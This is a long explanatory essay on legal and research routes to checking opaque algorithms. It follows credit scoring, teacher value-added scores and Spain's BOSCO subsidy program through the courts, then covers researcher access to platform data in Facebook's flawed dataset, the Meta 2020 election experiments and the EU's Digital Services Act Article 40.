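A criminal defendant can at least ask the trial judge to order the code disclosed. A person scored by a credit agency, school district or ministry usually has no trial under way and must first find a law that obliges somebody to answer. An Austrian phone customer used data protection law to ask for an explanation. Teachers in Houston used the US Constitution to try to stop their employer from dismissing people over scores that nobody could check. A Spanish newsroom used freedom of information law to ask for source code. All three won favourable rulings, but the rulings allowed very different checks.

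### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing that her credit standing was very good, so the explanation she received was for the opposite of the result that led to the refusal.

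The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. In December 2023 the same court had ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can count as the decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. That made it harder for Dun & Bradstreet to reply that the phone operator had made the decision. Without the ruling, customers could easily have had nobody to ask, since the operator does not know how the agency calculates its scores.

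Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain itself. The agency went to court, citing a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. That decision was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, concluded that the agency had already done enough, although it had sent CK nothing new. She sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert listed four things:

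- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the exact ranges within which different data get the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to hand over the scores it had calculated for other people under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. With the first four items, CK could have checked her data and redone the calculation. The other people's scores would have helped her find out whether the agency really used that formula. She still could not have done a validity check, because nothing on the list showed whether people with low scores fail to pay their phone bills.

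The Vienna court asked the EU's judges whether CK was entitled to all this. On 27 February 2025 they replied that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. A complex formula does not meet this standard on its own, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because most people could not follow either. The agency's remark about equal weighting also fell short, because it did not let CK understand how the agency had arrived at her score or why the two results contradicted each other. The judges said that the agency must explain this contradiction if the Vienna court finds that it exists.

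The judges also suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation may not reveal a mistake in the customer's data. The GDPR partly makes up for this with a separate right for people to see their data and check that they are correct. The judges added that the right of access also covers a profile that a company generates about someone, so CK can ask for the assessment that the phone operator actually received.

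If a company such as Dun & Bradstreet believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The EU's judges ruled this out because a country may not fix the result in advance.

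This is a kind of controlled access, but an official inspects the material rather than an expert of the customer's choosing. An official with both the formula and the explanation could notice a mismatch, and with the input data could redo the calculation. But the judgment only requires the authority to balance interests, and an authority with few technical staff may well do no more than that. The customer can check the inputs and gets some idea of the method. If she finds a mistake, she can contest the decision and ask for a person to review it, but this corrects only her case.

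National courts have begun to apply the ruling. In November 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred the SCHUFA case to the EU's Court of Justice, held that SCHUFA owed the woman who brought the case a fuller explanation of her score.

### Teachers whom nobody could tell how they had been scored

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston Independent School District judged many of its teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which is meant to measure how much a teacher improves pupils' test results. SAS, a private software company, calculated the scores with a program called EVAAS. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) outlines the method. EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain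 the result is, to give an index.

Suppose a teacher's pupils fall 3.00 points short of the expected progress and the standard error is 1.5. Her index is −2.00, and the district rates her "below" average. If they fall 3.03 points short, her index is −2.02 and she is rated "well below". That difference could affect whether she keeps her job. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it considered ineffective based on these scores. In 2012 it added poor value-added data to its list of reasons for not renewing a contract. In each of three school years, between 20% and 25% of the teachers in the ineffective group left.

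SAS treated its code as a trade secret and did not show it even to the district, which neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to check them. Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014. The district conceded that a teacher could not recalculate a score. The teachers' expert could not do it either, although he had seen far more of the code than any teacher could.

The teachers' legal argument started from their contracts, which gave most of them a right to their jobs for at least the length of the contract. Under the US Constitution, a public employer may not take such a right away without due process. Earlier rulings required the employer to give its reasons in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. The teachers relied most heavily on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers, whom the government had dismissed after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The laboratory's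 samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. The controllers knew how the laboratory generally worked and had been able to question its director, but they could not tell from this whether it had tested their samples correctly.

Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith agreed that the Houston teachers were in the same position. The district had given them a general description of EVAAS and lists of the pupils linked to them. The district argued that nobody has a constitutional right to reproduce a score "down to the last decimal point". The judge answered that SAS calculated scores to two decimal places and that an error of one hundredth could change a teacher's rating.

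According to the district's own answers to common questions, a teacher also could not have a wrong score recalculated separately, because SAS would have to run the analysis again for the whole district, which would cost money and might change every other teacher's report. A much simpler system has the same difficulty. Suppose four teachers' pupils gain 8, 10, 10 and 16 points, so the average is 11 and the first teacher is 3 points below it. If the 16 turns out to be a typing error for 12, the average falls to 10 and she is only 2 points below. Nothing in her own file was wrong, and she could not have found the error without seeing a colleague's. In a comparison with a whole state, a single correction would usually have a tiny effect, but it may still move a teacher who is near a cut-off across it.

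The opinion does not establish that any particular score was wrong. It defines an accurate score as one that SAS calculated by its own method, with the right data and properly working software. In the terms used here, the teachers had a right to an input check and a computation check. A validity check tests whether the score measures good teaching, and the teachers lost on this point. They argued that the scores were biased against teachers of certain classes and changed erratically from year to year. But a public employer needs only a rational basis for its policy, a very low standard, and the judge held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' own experts also accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

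The Houston judge wrote that when a public employer makes such serious decisions with a secret algorithm that cannot meet the requirements of due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. This approach would avoid the problem that CK faced for years. If the company that refused her could not use the score until it could be checked, nobody would have to decide how much of the formula she may see. But the Houston ruling depends on the employer being a public body. A private school could have dismissed the same teachers on the same scores without breaching the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

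The opinion only denied the district a win without a trial, and the two sides settled later that year. AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the American Federation of Teachers, gives the main terms. The district agreed not to dismiss any teacher over a value-added score that the teacher cannot independently test or challenge. It also agreed to set up a panel on teacher appraisal and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs. None of the terms in the press release provided for recalculating old scores or giving anyone their job back. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

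A dispute in Arkansas uncovered errors of the kind the Houston teachers feared. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people could have, a decision nurses had largely made themselves. Many people lost hours, and Legal Aid of Arkansas sued. The Verge reported in 2018 that the litigation revealed two mistakes by the company running the software. The company had used a version that did not properly account for diabetes, and it had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. A patient who knew only that her hours had gone down could not have discovered either mistake. State courts stopped the use of the algorithm for everyone because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting it.

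### Spain's electricity subsidy

Spain gives poorer and otherwise vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. The government tightened the conditions in 2017, and existing recipients had to reapply by the end of 2018. Electricity companies process the applications with BOSCO, a program owned by the responsible ministry. It looks up applicants in tax, social security and other official databases and reports whether they qualify.

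Civio, a non-profit newsroom, had been explaining the new rules to its readers. With Spain's market regulator, it also built an online tool that told people whether they were entitled to the discount. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that the newsroom then received dozens of calls from people whose applications had been wrongly refused. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2026) describes one of them, a widowed pensioner who had applied under the income test. Her pension and widowhood could have entitled her to the discount even if her income was over the limit, but BOSCO rejected her automatically.

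The online tool gave applicants a nearly independent computation, since its makers had worked from the same law. Anyone who got a yes from the tool and a no from BOSCO had good reason to complain, but could not tell whether BOSCO had the wrong data about them or had applied the wrong rule.

In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, its source code and anything else that would show how it worked. The ministry did not answer. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered it to release everything except the code. The Supreme Court's judgment in the case, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), describes the two documents Civio received. One was a functional analysis, which sets out what the program does and how. The other listed the situations an applicant might be in and how BOSCO would respond to each.

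Those documents were enough for Civio to show that BOSCO was refusing people who qualified, and Civio reported the faults to the government. In court, it named two of these faults. BOSCO denied the discount to widows and asked large families for a form of consent that the law did not require. Anyone who compares the design documents with the law can find mistakes of this kind without the code, because they are in the method itself. This is a validity check, and an unusually easy one because the law defines the right answer, whereas checking a credit score would require waiting to see who repays.

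Nobody outside the ministry knows how many refusals these errors caused. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* reports that half a million people who might have been eligible did not get the subsidy. According to Civio, 1.1 million people received it out of about 5.5 million who could have. Civio blamed the complicated procedure and the lack of information as well as the software, so neither figure measures BOSCO's mistakes.

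### Why the lower courts kept BOSCO's code secret

Civio went to court for the code because the design documents could not show whether the program followed its design. The first court ruled against it in December 2021, holding that the two documents already revealed how BOSCO worked and whether it worked correctly. The court also reasoned that a public authority, not a program, makes the decision, and that a refused applicant can appeal against it. The National Court agreed in April 2024 and added that the state can own intellectual property in its software just as a company can.

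Both courts relied heavily on security concerns. A senior technology official at the Ministry of Industry, whose unit ran BOSCO, warned that an attacker could study the code for a flaw nobody else knew about, then reach databases showing who has a disability or has suffered gender-based violence. He also thought someone might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) replies that well-written code would not contain the passwords for those databases. It also points out that the government had published the code of Radar Covid, its contact-tracing app, and invited the public to help improve it.

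The first court's argument about appeals has weaknesses. BOSCO does not give reasons for its answer, so a refused widow would have to guess what went wrong before she could object. Even if she won her appeal, the program would go on refusing other widows. A description of the program also cannot replace a computation check.

In September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned the rulings and ordered the government to hand over the code. According to Civio's (2025) summary of the judgment, the court considered that BOSCO decides automatically instead of advising an official. An official who misreads a form harms one applicant, but a mistake in the program has a "multiplier effect" and can deny the discount to thousands. The judges also noted that no independent authority supervises such programs.

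The court held that intellectual property and security can still limit access to code, but a public body has to show a specific danger, and judges must weigh it against the public's interest. The government had never explained what it would lose if others saw a program it did not sell. The court accepted that publication carries security risks, but it thought programmers can generally foresee them and design the software accordingly. Outside readers might also find weaknesses the ministry had missed. The lower courts had accepted the experts' general warnings without question, and by that reasoning no one could ever obtain the code of any public program.

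The government had still not given Civio the code by the end of 2025, according to Civio's annual report for that year, which lists enforcing the judgment among the goals for 2026. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, where the newsroom publishes its documents from the case, includes the functional analysis and the test cases but no source code. The delay is not unusual in Spain, where Civio counted more than a thousand transparency rulings that public bodies had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025.

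In August 2026 the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports lawsuits over digital rights, announced a €25,000 grant for the next stage. According to *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026), Civio will record which public bodies refuse to follow the BOSCO ruling and what arguments they give, then choose two or three cases to take to court. Civio's first targets include algorithms in the social security system and the public employment service.

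With the code, Civio could compare BOSCO line by line with its specification and with the law. Civio would also need to know which version it had received. It asked in 2018 for the program then in use, and a later version might no longer contain the fault that caused a pensioner to be refused that year. The code doesn't include the tax office's data about her, so she would still have to request her own records. An error in the code would probably affect everyone in the same situation, but the judgment only gives access to information. Somebody else would have to find the people BOSCO had wrongly refused and pay them what they had missed.

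### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, hiring, school admissions and public benefits.

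The GDPR right that CK used applies only if a machine alone makes the decision, so a company may try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. Article 86 also applies when a person reads the score and then decides. But it puts the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system, which may know as little about a supplier's model as Houston's school district knew about EVAAS. Article 86 would probably not have helped the Spanish pensioner, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

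It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act. In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Those rules are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so as written, the right already applies. However, the provision that defines which systems are high-risk is in the postponed chapter. A bank could argue that none of its systems legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so it doesn't have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86 before then. Until a court decides the point, someone in CK's position would do better to rely on the GDPR.

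### Newer rights in Britain and the United States

Before the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations could make important decisions by machine alone only in a few situations. The Act generally allows such decisions unless they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and have a person intervene. The Act counts a decision as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so decisions that an employee approves without looking should still count as automated.

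The United States has no general federal right of this kind. Long-standing federal laws require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and credit bureaus to investigate entries that consumers dispute. Several states have gone further. Minnesota's privacy law lets people question the result of an automated profile, see the data behind it and, if the data were wrong, have the decision reconsidered. The law largely excludes data already covered by federal credit and banking laws, so it helps rejected tenants more than rejected borrowers.

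California's privacy regulator has written rules for systems that replace or largely replace human judgement in areas such as jobs, housing and lending. A person can ask how the system used their information to produce its output, but the business may withhold trade secrets. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026.

| Rule | Applies from | What a person can demand | Checks it makes possible |
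|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86, AI Act (EU) | 2 August 2026, but open to dispute until December 2027 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Input, if the explanation names the facts used |
| Data (Use and Access) Act (UK) | 5 February 2026 | Information about the decision, human intervention and a chance to contest it | Input, together with the existing right to see one's data |
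| Minnesota's privacy law | 31 July 2025 | The reason, the data used, and a new decision if the data were wrong | Input |
| California's privacy rules | 1 January 2027 for systems already in use | The logic, the output and how the business used it | Input, and part of a computation check if the business reveals the parameters |
| Colorado's new law | 1 January 2027 | An explanation after an unfavourable decision, correction of wrong data and human review | Input |

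None of these rules gives the individual a version check, because the business itself describes what its system did. A signed record from the time of the decision would be harder to rewrite. The rules also don't let a person force a validity check. A human reviewer could conclude that the score is a poor guide for someone like the nurse who moves with each hospital contract, but the reviewer usually works for the company and has only the nurse's file.

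A successful challenge under any of these rules changes only one decision. If a complaint reveals that a business's program has been miscounting months for a year, the complainant's right does not extend to the other people the business refused. A regulator can investigate on their behalf, but only if it learns of the fault, and a business that quietly corrects one file has little reason to report it.

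## What can researchers establish with restricted access to a company's data?

Researchers need the records of thousands or millions of people to find out whether a program treats a whole group wrongly, and often only the company has them. A refused borrower can ask to see her own file, but she can't tell from one file how the program treats a group. Some companies let researchers use such records under conditions. Most of the experience with this so far comes from social media, where the closed system is the program that decides which posts each user sees.

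### Who controls the data

A company can release a dataset under a contract that limits what researchers may do with it. Researchers work on their own computers, but the company chooses what to include and often replaces individual records with totals. Alternatively, researchers can work with detailed records in a secure room or on a locked-down remote desktop, and take out only results that someone has checked. National statistics offices have long handled tax and census records this way.

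In a remote query, researchers send a program to the company, which runs it on records the researchers never see and returns the answer. In a joint study, company employees and outside academics plan the work together, and the employees handle the raw data.

| Arrangement | Who prepares the data | Who can see individual records | Who runs the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset under contract | The company | Often only the company | The researchers |
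| Secure room | The company or an archive | The researchers, inside the room | The researchers |
| Remote query | The company | The company | The company's computers, with the researchers' code |
| Joint study | The company's staff | The company's staff | Company staff and academics, with shared code |

Researchers can usually check the arithmetic under any of these arrangements. Checking the inputs is much harder, because the company prepares the data and outsiders rarely have anything to compare it with.

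### The missing half of Facebook's American users

In 2018 Facebook promised to share data on how people interact with links, so that academics could study misinformation. It shared the data through Social Science One, a partnership led by Gary King of Harvard and the law professor Nate Persily. The table had about 10 trillion cells. It covered every web address that users had shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017, and gave the number of views, clicks, shares and reactions by country, age, gender and political leaning.

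In August 2021, Facebook published a separate report on the content that Americans had seen most. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed that it did not match the data the company had given researchers, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). On 10 September, Facebook admitted that it had accidentally left American users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its users there, out of the researchers' data. The data for other countries were unaffected.

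Researchers had been using the flawed version since February 2020. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* quotes a Washington Post report in which King said that dozens of papers relied on that version. Facebook apologised by email and on a call with 47 people, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021).

Rerunning a study would not have exposed the error, because the same incomplete table produces the same result every time. The individual figures need not have looked odd either. Suppose politically engaged users click on 1,000 links, 100 of them to fake news, and everyone else clicks on 1,000 links, 40 of them to fake news. The true share of clicks that go to fake news is 7%, but a table that covers only the first group gives 10%, even though it counts that group's clicks correctly.

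Those percentages are close to the ones in a real paper. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) redid the study, which they had published only weeks before the announcement. They had compared Facebook's table with the browsing of a representative panel run by the research company Nielsen. Fake news made up 10% of clicks in Facebook's table but only 2.5% in the panel. They attributed most of the difference to the 100-share minimum, because people are more likely to share fake news publicly than other links. With the corrected data, the 10% fell to 7%, so Facebook's table still overstated the share of fake news, but by a factor of about three instead of four.

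The original paper contained a clue to the error. When Allen and colleagues applied the 100-share minimum to the Nielsen panel, they got 7%, not 10%, and were not sure why a gap remained. One possibility was that the sources covered phones and desktop computers differently. The gap disappeared in the corrected table.

The mistake had made Facebook look worse than it was, so it was probably not deliberate. The paper held up, but that does not show that the others were sound. Leaving out people with no detectable political leaning might do little harm to a study of how liberals and conservatives differ, but it could make an estimate for all Americans badly wrong. King said nobody could know the damage until Facebook supplied corrected data and researchers reanalysed it. Each team then had to redo its own work.

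### Questions about data that outsiders never see

Facebook had reason to share totals instead of individual records after a 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of users through an academic's app. Remote queries are meant to give researchers more detail than totals do, without the risk of releasing individual records.

The best-known trial grew out of the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies to act against terrorist content, made after the 2019 attack on two mosques in New Zealand. In September 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft launched a project to study recommendation algorithms with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that outside researchers audited the recommendation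 systems of LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. OpenDP, a project that makes software for protecting personal data in statistics, says LinkedIn opened about 70 million rows of data recording what its system had shown users.

The researchers used a program called PySyft. In a typical PySyft study, the company publishes an invented table with the same columns as the real one. A researcher writes code, tests it on the invented table, and submits the code to the company. Someone there reviews the code and runs it on the real table, and the researcher gets only the result.

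Even a total can reveal information about one person. If a researcher asks how many people in a town saw an advertisement, then asks the same about everyone except one resident, the difference reveals whether that resident saw it. OpenDP's software prevents this with differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer. Because one person can change a count by at most 1, a common method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, where ε is a number that sets how much privacy the users give up. If ε is 0.1, the answer is off by 10 on average, which hardly matters for a count of 40,000 but makes a count of 12 useless. Researchers also have a limited privacy budget, because someone who repeated a question thousands of times could average out the noise.

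Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) reports that the project had completed its first phase by the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Going from the launch to working audits on a few platforms therefore took more than two years. Later audits should be quicker, since most of the software can presumably be reused.

The method has limits that more practice won't remove. Researchers who never see individual rows can't notice strange ones, and they can learn little about small groups. The answers also cover only the rows the company put in the table. If Facebook had offered its 2021 data by remote query, researchers would have received privacy-protected answers about the wrong half of the population. Records of what a system showed people also can't establish how it affected them. If a study found that angrier users saw angrier posts, researchers wouldn't know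 whether the posts made them angry or the system had learned what they liked. Finding out takes an experiment, which a company can run on its own platform more easily than anyone else.

### An experiment inside Facebook

In early 2020 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to study that year's US presidential election with outside academics. Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the 17-member outside team. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* says King and Persily had recommended them to the company, and calls the access "no-strings-attached".

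The academics negotiated strong terms. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) explain in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that the lead academic authors had the final say on the plan, the analysis and the text, and that Meta could not block any result. The academics registered their plans publicly before the data were available, so nobody could change the question unnoticed after seeing the results. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company.

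Nyhan and colleagues tested whether people become less polarised when they see less from their own political side. A Facebook program scored every user from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and scored pages and groups by their audiences. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook ranked everything from friends, pages and groups on the same side lower for half of the 23,377 participants. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of the posts these participants saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Surveys after the election found no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, a small amount.

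For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid some Facebook and Instagram users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and others $25 to stay off for one week. Staying away barely changed polarisation, voter turnout or views on whether the election was legitimate. It may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, but the estimate did not meet the standard of proof the researchers had set in advance. Of the 10.6 million people invited on Facebook, 19,857 ended up in the main sample, so the results describe people willing to give up Facebook for the money.

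The most widely discussed experiment replaced Facebook's ranking with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. Andrew Guess of Princeton and his colleagues published it in *Science* in July 2023. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platform and saw more political posts. They also saw more from untrustworthy sources, whose share of the feed was 40.9% lower under Facebook's own ranking. But their political attitudes did not change significantly over the three months. Guess and his colleagues concluded that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of trends such as growing polarisation.

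Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the first four studies added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation. The experiments lasted weeks or months and involved people who had often used Facebook for years, so they could not measure the effects of that earlier use. Nyhan and colleagues also point out that showing people more like-minded posts might have an effect even though showing them fewer did not.

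Later evidence from X supports that caution. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment in which Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users to a ranked or a chronological feed. Users who switched to the ranked feed moved towards more conservative opinions, but those who switched away from it did not move back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. Guess and colleagues tested only the switch away from ranking. If Facebook works similarly, their experiment could have missed an effect that ranking had already had. However, X in the 2020s is a different platform, and the shift there was in opinions, not in hostility between the parties.

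### "Independence by permission"

The project appointed Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, as an independent observer, or rapporteur. He spent more than 500 hours observing the project and attended 350 online meetings. He also conducted 41 interviews and read emails, drafts and the project's governing documents. In *Science* he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy. But he thought the project should not be a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta.

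Wagner told Hendrix (2023), in the interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the academics could decide how to analyse the data, but Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. He said the academics could test only changes such as a chronological feed or a break from Facebook, and Meta did not let them design new versions of the feed that might reduce polarisation.

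The outside researchers never held the data on individual users, because that would have required becoming temporary Meta employees, which they had decided against to protect their independence. Instead, they checked code and sometimes watched on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it. They also had little influence over the underlying data, such as Facebook's own scores for users' politics.

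Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything else. He saw one possible example. Meta had refused a team's request for data on who was connected to whom. After *Science* accepted the paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have such data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have done it. A different team in the same project was already using another form of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

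Meta's staff also influenced the order of publication. They recommended starting with the experiments, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to find large effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse, so this advice may have been innocent. Either way, the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame.

### The emergency changes

Around the November 2020 election, Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its systems, many of them meant to slow false claims of voter fraud. The chronological-feed experiment was under way at the time. Its control group had Facebook's usual ranking, so the changes altered the baseline for the comparison. The 2023 paper on the experiment did not mention the changes.

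In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (*Science*, September 2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues drew attention to this using the same Social Science One dataset that Facebook had corrected three years earlier. They sorted more than a thousand news outlets by Media Bias/Fact Check's reliability ratings and counted the weekly views of their news links. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, unreliable outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. The researchers concluded that the emergency changes might explain a considerable part of the 40.9% difference in the experiment.

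A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could have affected the result. Suppose untrustworthy posts made up 100 units of the chronological feed and 59 of Facebook's. If the changes had cut Facebook's figure by 24%, its ordinary ranking would have shown 59 / 0.76 = 78 units, which is 22% less than the chronological feed instead of 41% less. This assumes that the changes applied throughout the experiment, but the election fell on day 41 of 91. Bagchi and colleagues also defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge in false claims after the election could have hidden part of the changes' effect. On these figures, Facebook's ordinary ranking would probably still have shown people less untrustworthy material than a chronological feed, though by a smaller margin than the paper suggested.

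Guess and colleagues replied that their results compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time. They agreed that readers should not apply the findings to other periods, as Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports. They noted that the paper had warned that a different ranking system might give different results, and they stood by their overall conclusions. This is a fair defence of the measurement, but it is less convincing as a defence of the paper's broad statement about "social media algorithms", since readers had no way of knowing that the ranking was unusual.

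The study of like-minded sources ran over the same dates, but it is probably less vulnerable. Both of its groups had a ranked feed, so most emergency changes would have affected them alike.

Facebook had announced some of the measures publicly, and Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming. Wagner told the editor that the project's researchers had not discussed the measures much. There is still no full public list of the 63 measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. One measure pushed down posts with phrases about voter fraud until 30 November, more than three weeks before the experiment ended. So the control group's feed seems to have changed at least twice.

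With a dated list of major changes, Guess and colleagues could have compared the two feeds separately before and after each one. Comparing exposure would have been fairly easy, because Facebook recorded what participants saw every day. The method would have worked less well for political attitudes, because the surveys that measured them came after the election.

### Errors the company does not know about or does not mention

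Facebook does not seem to have known in 2020 that half its American users were missing from the researchers' table, but it certainly knew about the temporary emergency changes to its ranking. Neither problem was visible in the data it gave researchers, so anyone who had only that data would have had little chance of noticing either one. Giglietto found the missing users by comparing two sets of figures that the company had produced for different purposes. Bagchi and colleagues became suspicious when they realised that the experiment had run while the ranking changes were in place, and they then used a separate Facebook dataset to estimate the effect.

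At the start, researchers can ask the company for totals that it also reports elsewhere, such as the number of users or the views of its most popular pages, and check that the dataset adds up to them. They can also ask for a dated log of changes to the ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues note that scientists register their plans in advance but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, so a company could in theory improve its ranking system when it knows that researchers are watching. There is no evidence that Facebook did this in 2020, when it had a different, obvious reason to change its ranking. A contract could also oblige the company to report anything it knows that might affect the results, because researchers can't ask precise questions about things they have never heard of.

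Evidence from outside the company is even better. Nielsen's panel, for example, did not depend on Facebook. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment run without a platform's help. The researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024 and used a browser extension to rearrange their feeds as they read. People who saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democracy felt slightly warmer towards that party, and people who saw more felt colder. The extension works only on posts that reach the browser, so researchers can't use it to learn why X chose them.

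Second sources have become harder to get. X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, in 2024. By September 2024, Meta had gone two years without updating the dataset that Bagchi and colleagues used. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to judge new protections for teenagers if researchers can't see the data. She worked on a British taskforce whose final report identified "significant barriers" to research. Gardener (2026) summarises the report in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*.

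### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union has tried to give researchers a legal right to data, so that they do not depend on a company's permission. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets them request data from online platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month, to study "systemic risks" such as harm to elections, public health or children. They apply to the company for data that are already public, and to a national regulator, known as a Digital Services Coordinator, for internal data.

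Applicants must belong to a research organisation, but it need not be in the EU. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, protect the data and commit to publishing their results. They may request only the data their research needs. The regulator in the applicant's country can give an opinion, but the regulator where the platform has its European base decides. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

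If the regulator approves a request, it sends the request to the company, which has 15 days to ask for changes. The company can ask only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must then propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The regulator decides within another 15 days. So a company can argue for a secure room or a remote query instead of a copy of the data, but it can't refuse a request just by claiming that the data contains trade secrets. In Meta's election project, by contrast, nobody could overrule the company when it refused to provide data.

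The procedure for requesting internal data opened in October 2025. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a team that applied on the first day. The team wanted TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and the company's internal guidelines for moderators. They applied through the Dutch regulator. In February 2026 the Irish regulator, which makes the decision, rejected the application because it failed five of seven conditions. The regulator found that the team had not proved they were researchers, although they worked full-time at two universities, because their documents were not in one of its official languages. It also found that they had not said enough about security, commercial independence, what they would publish, or why they needed the data and the periods they had chosen.

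Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on the procedure, so inexperience is only part of the explanation. The team had prepared the application like a request for a research grant, and now think it should be a legal filing by the university, with help from its lawyers and security staff. They accept that such sensitive data need strict safeguards. But even if they had received the data, they could not have shown them to their paper's referees, who would have had to take the figures on trust.

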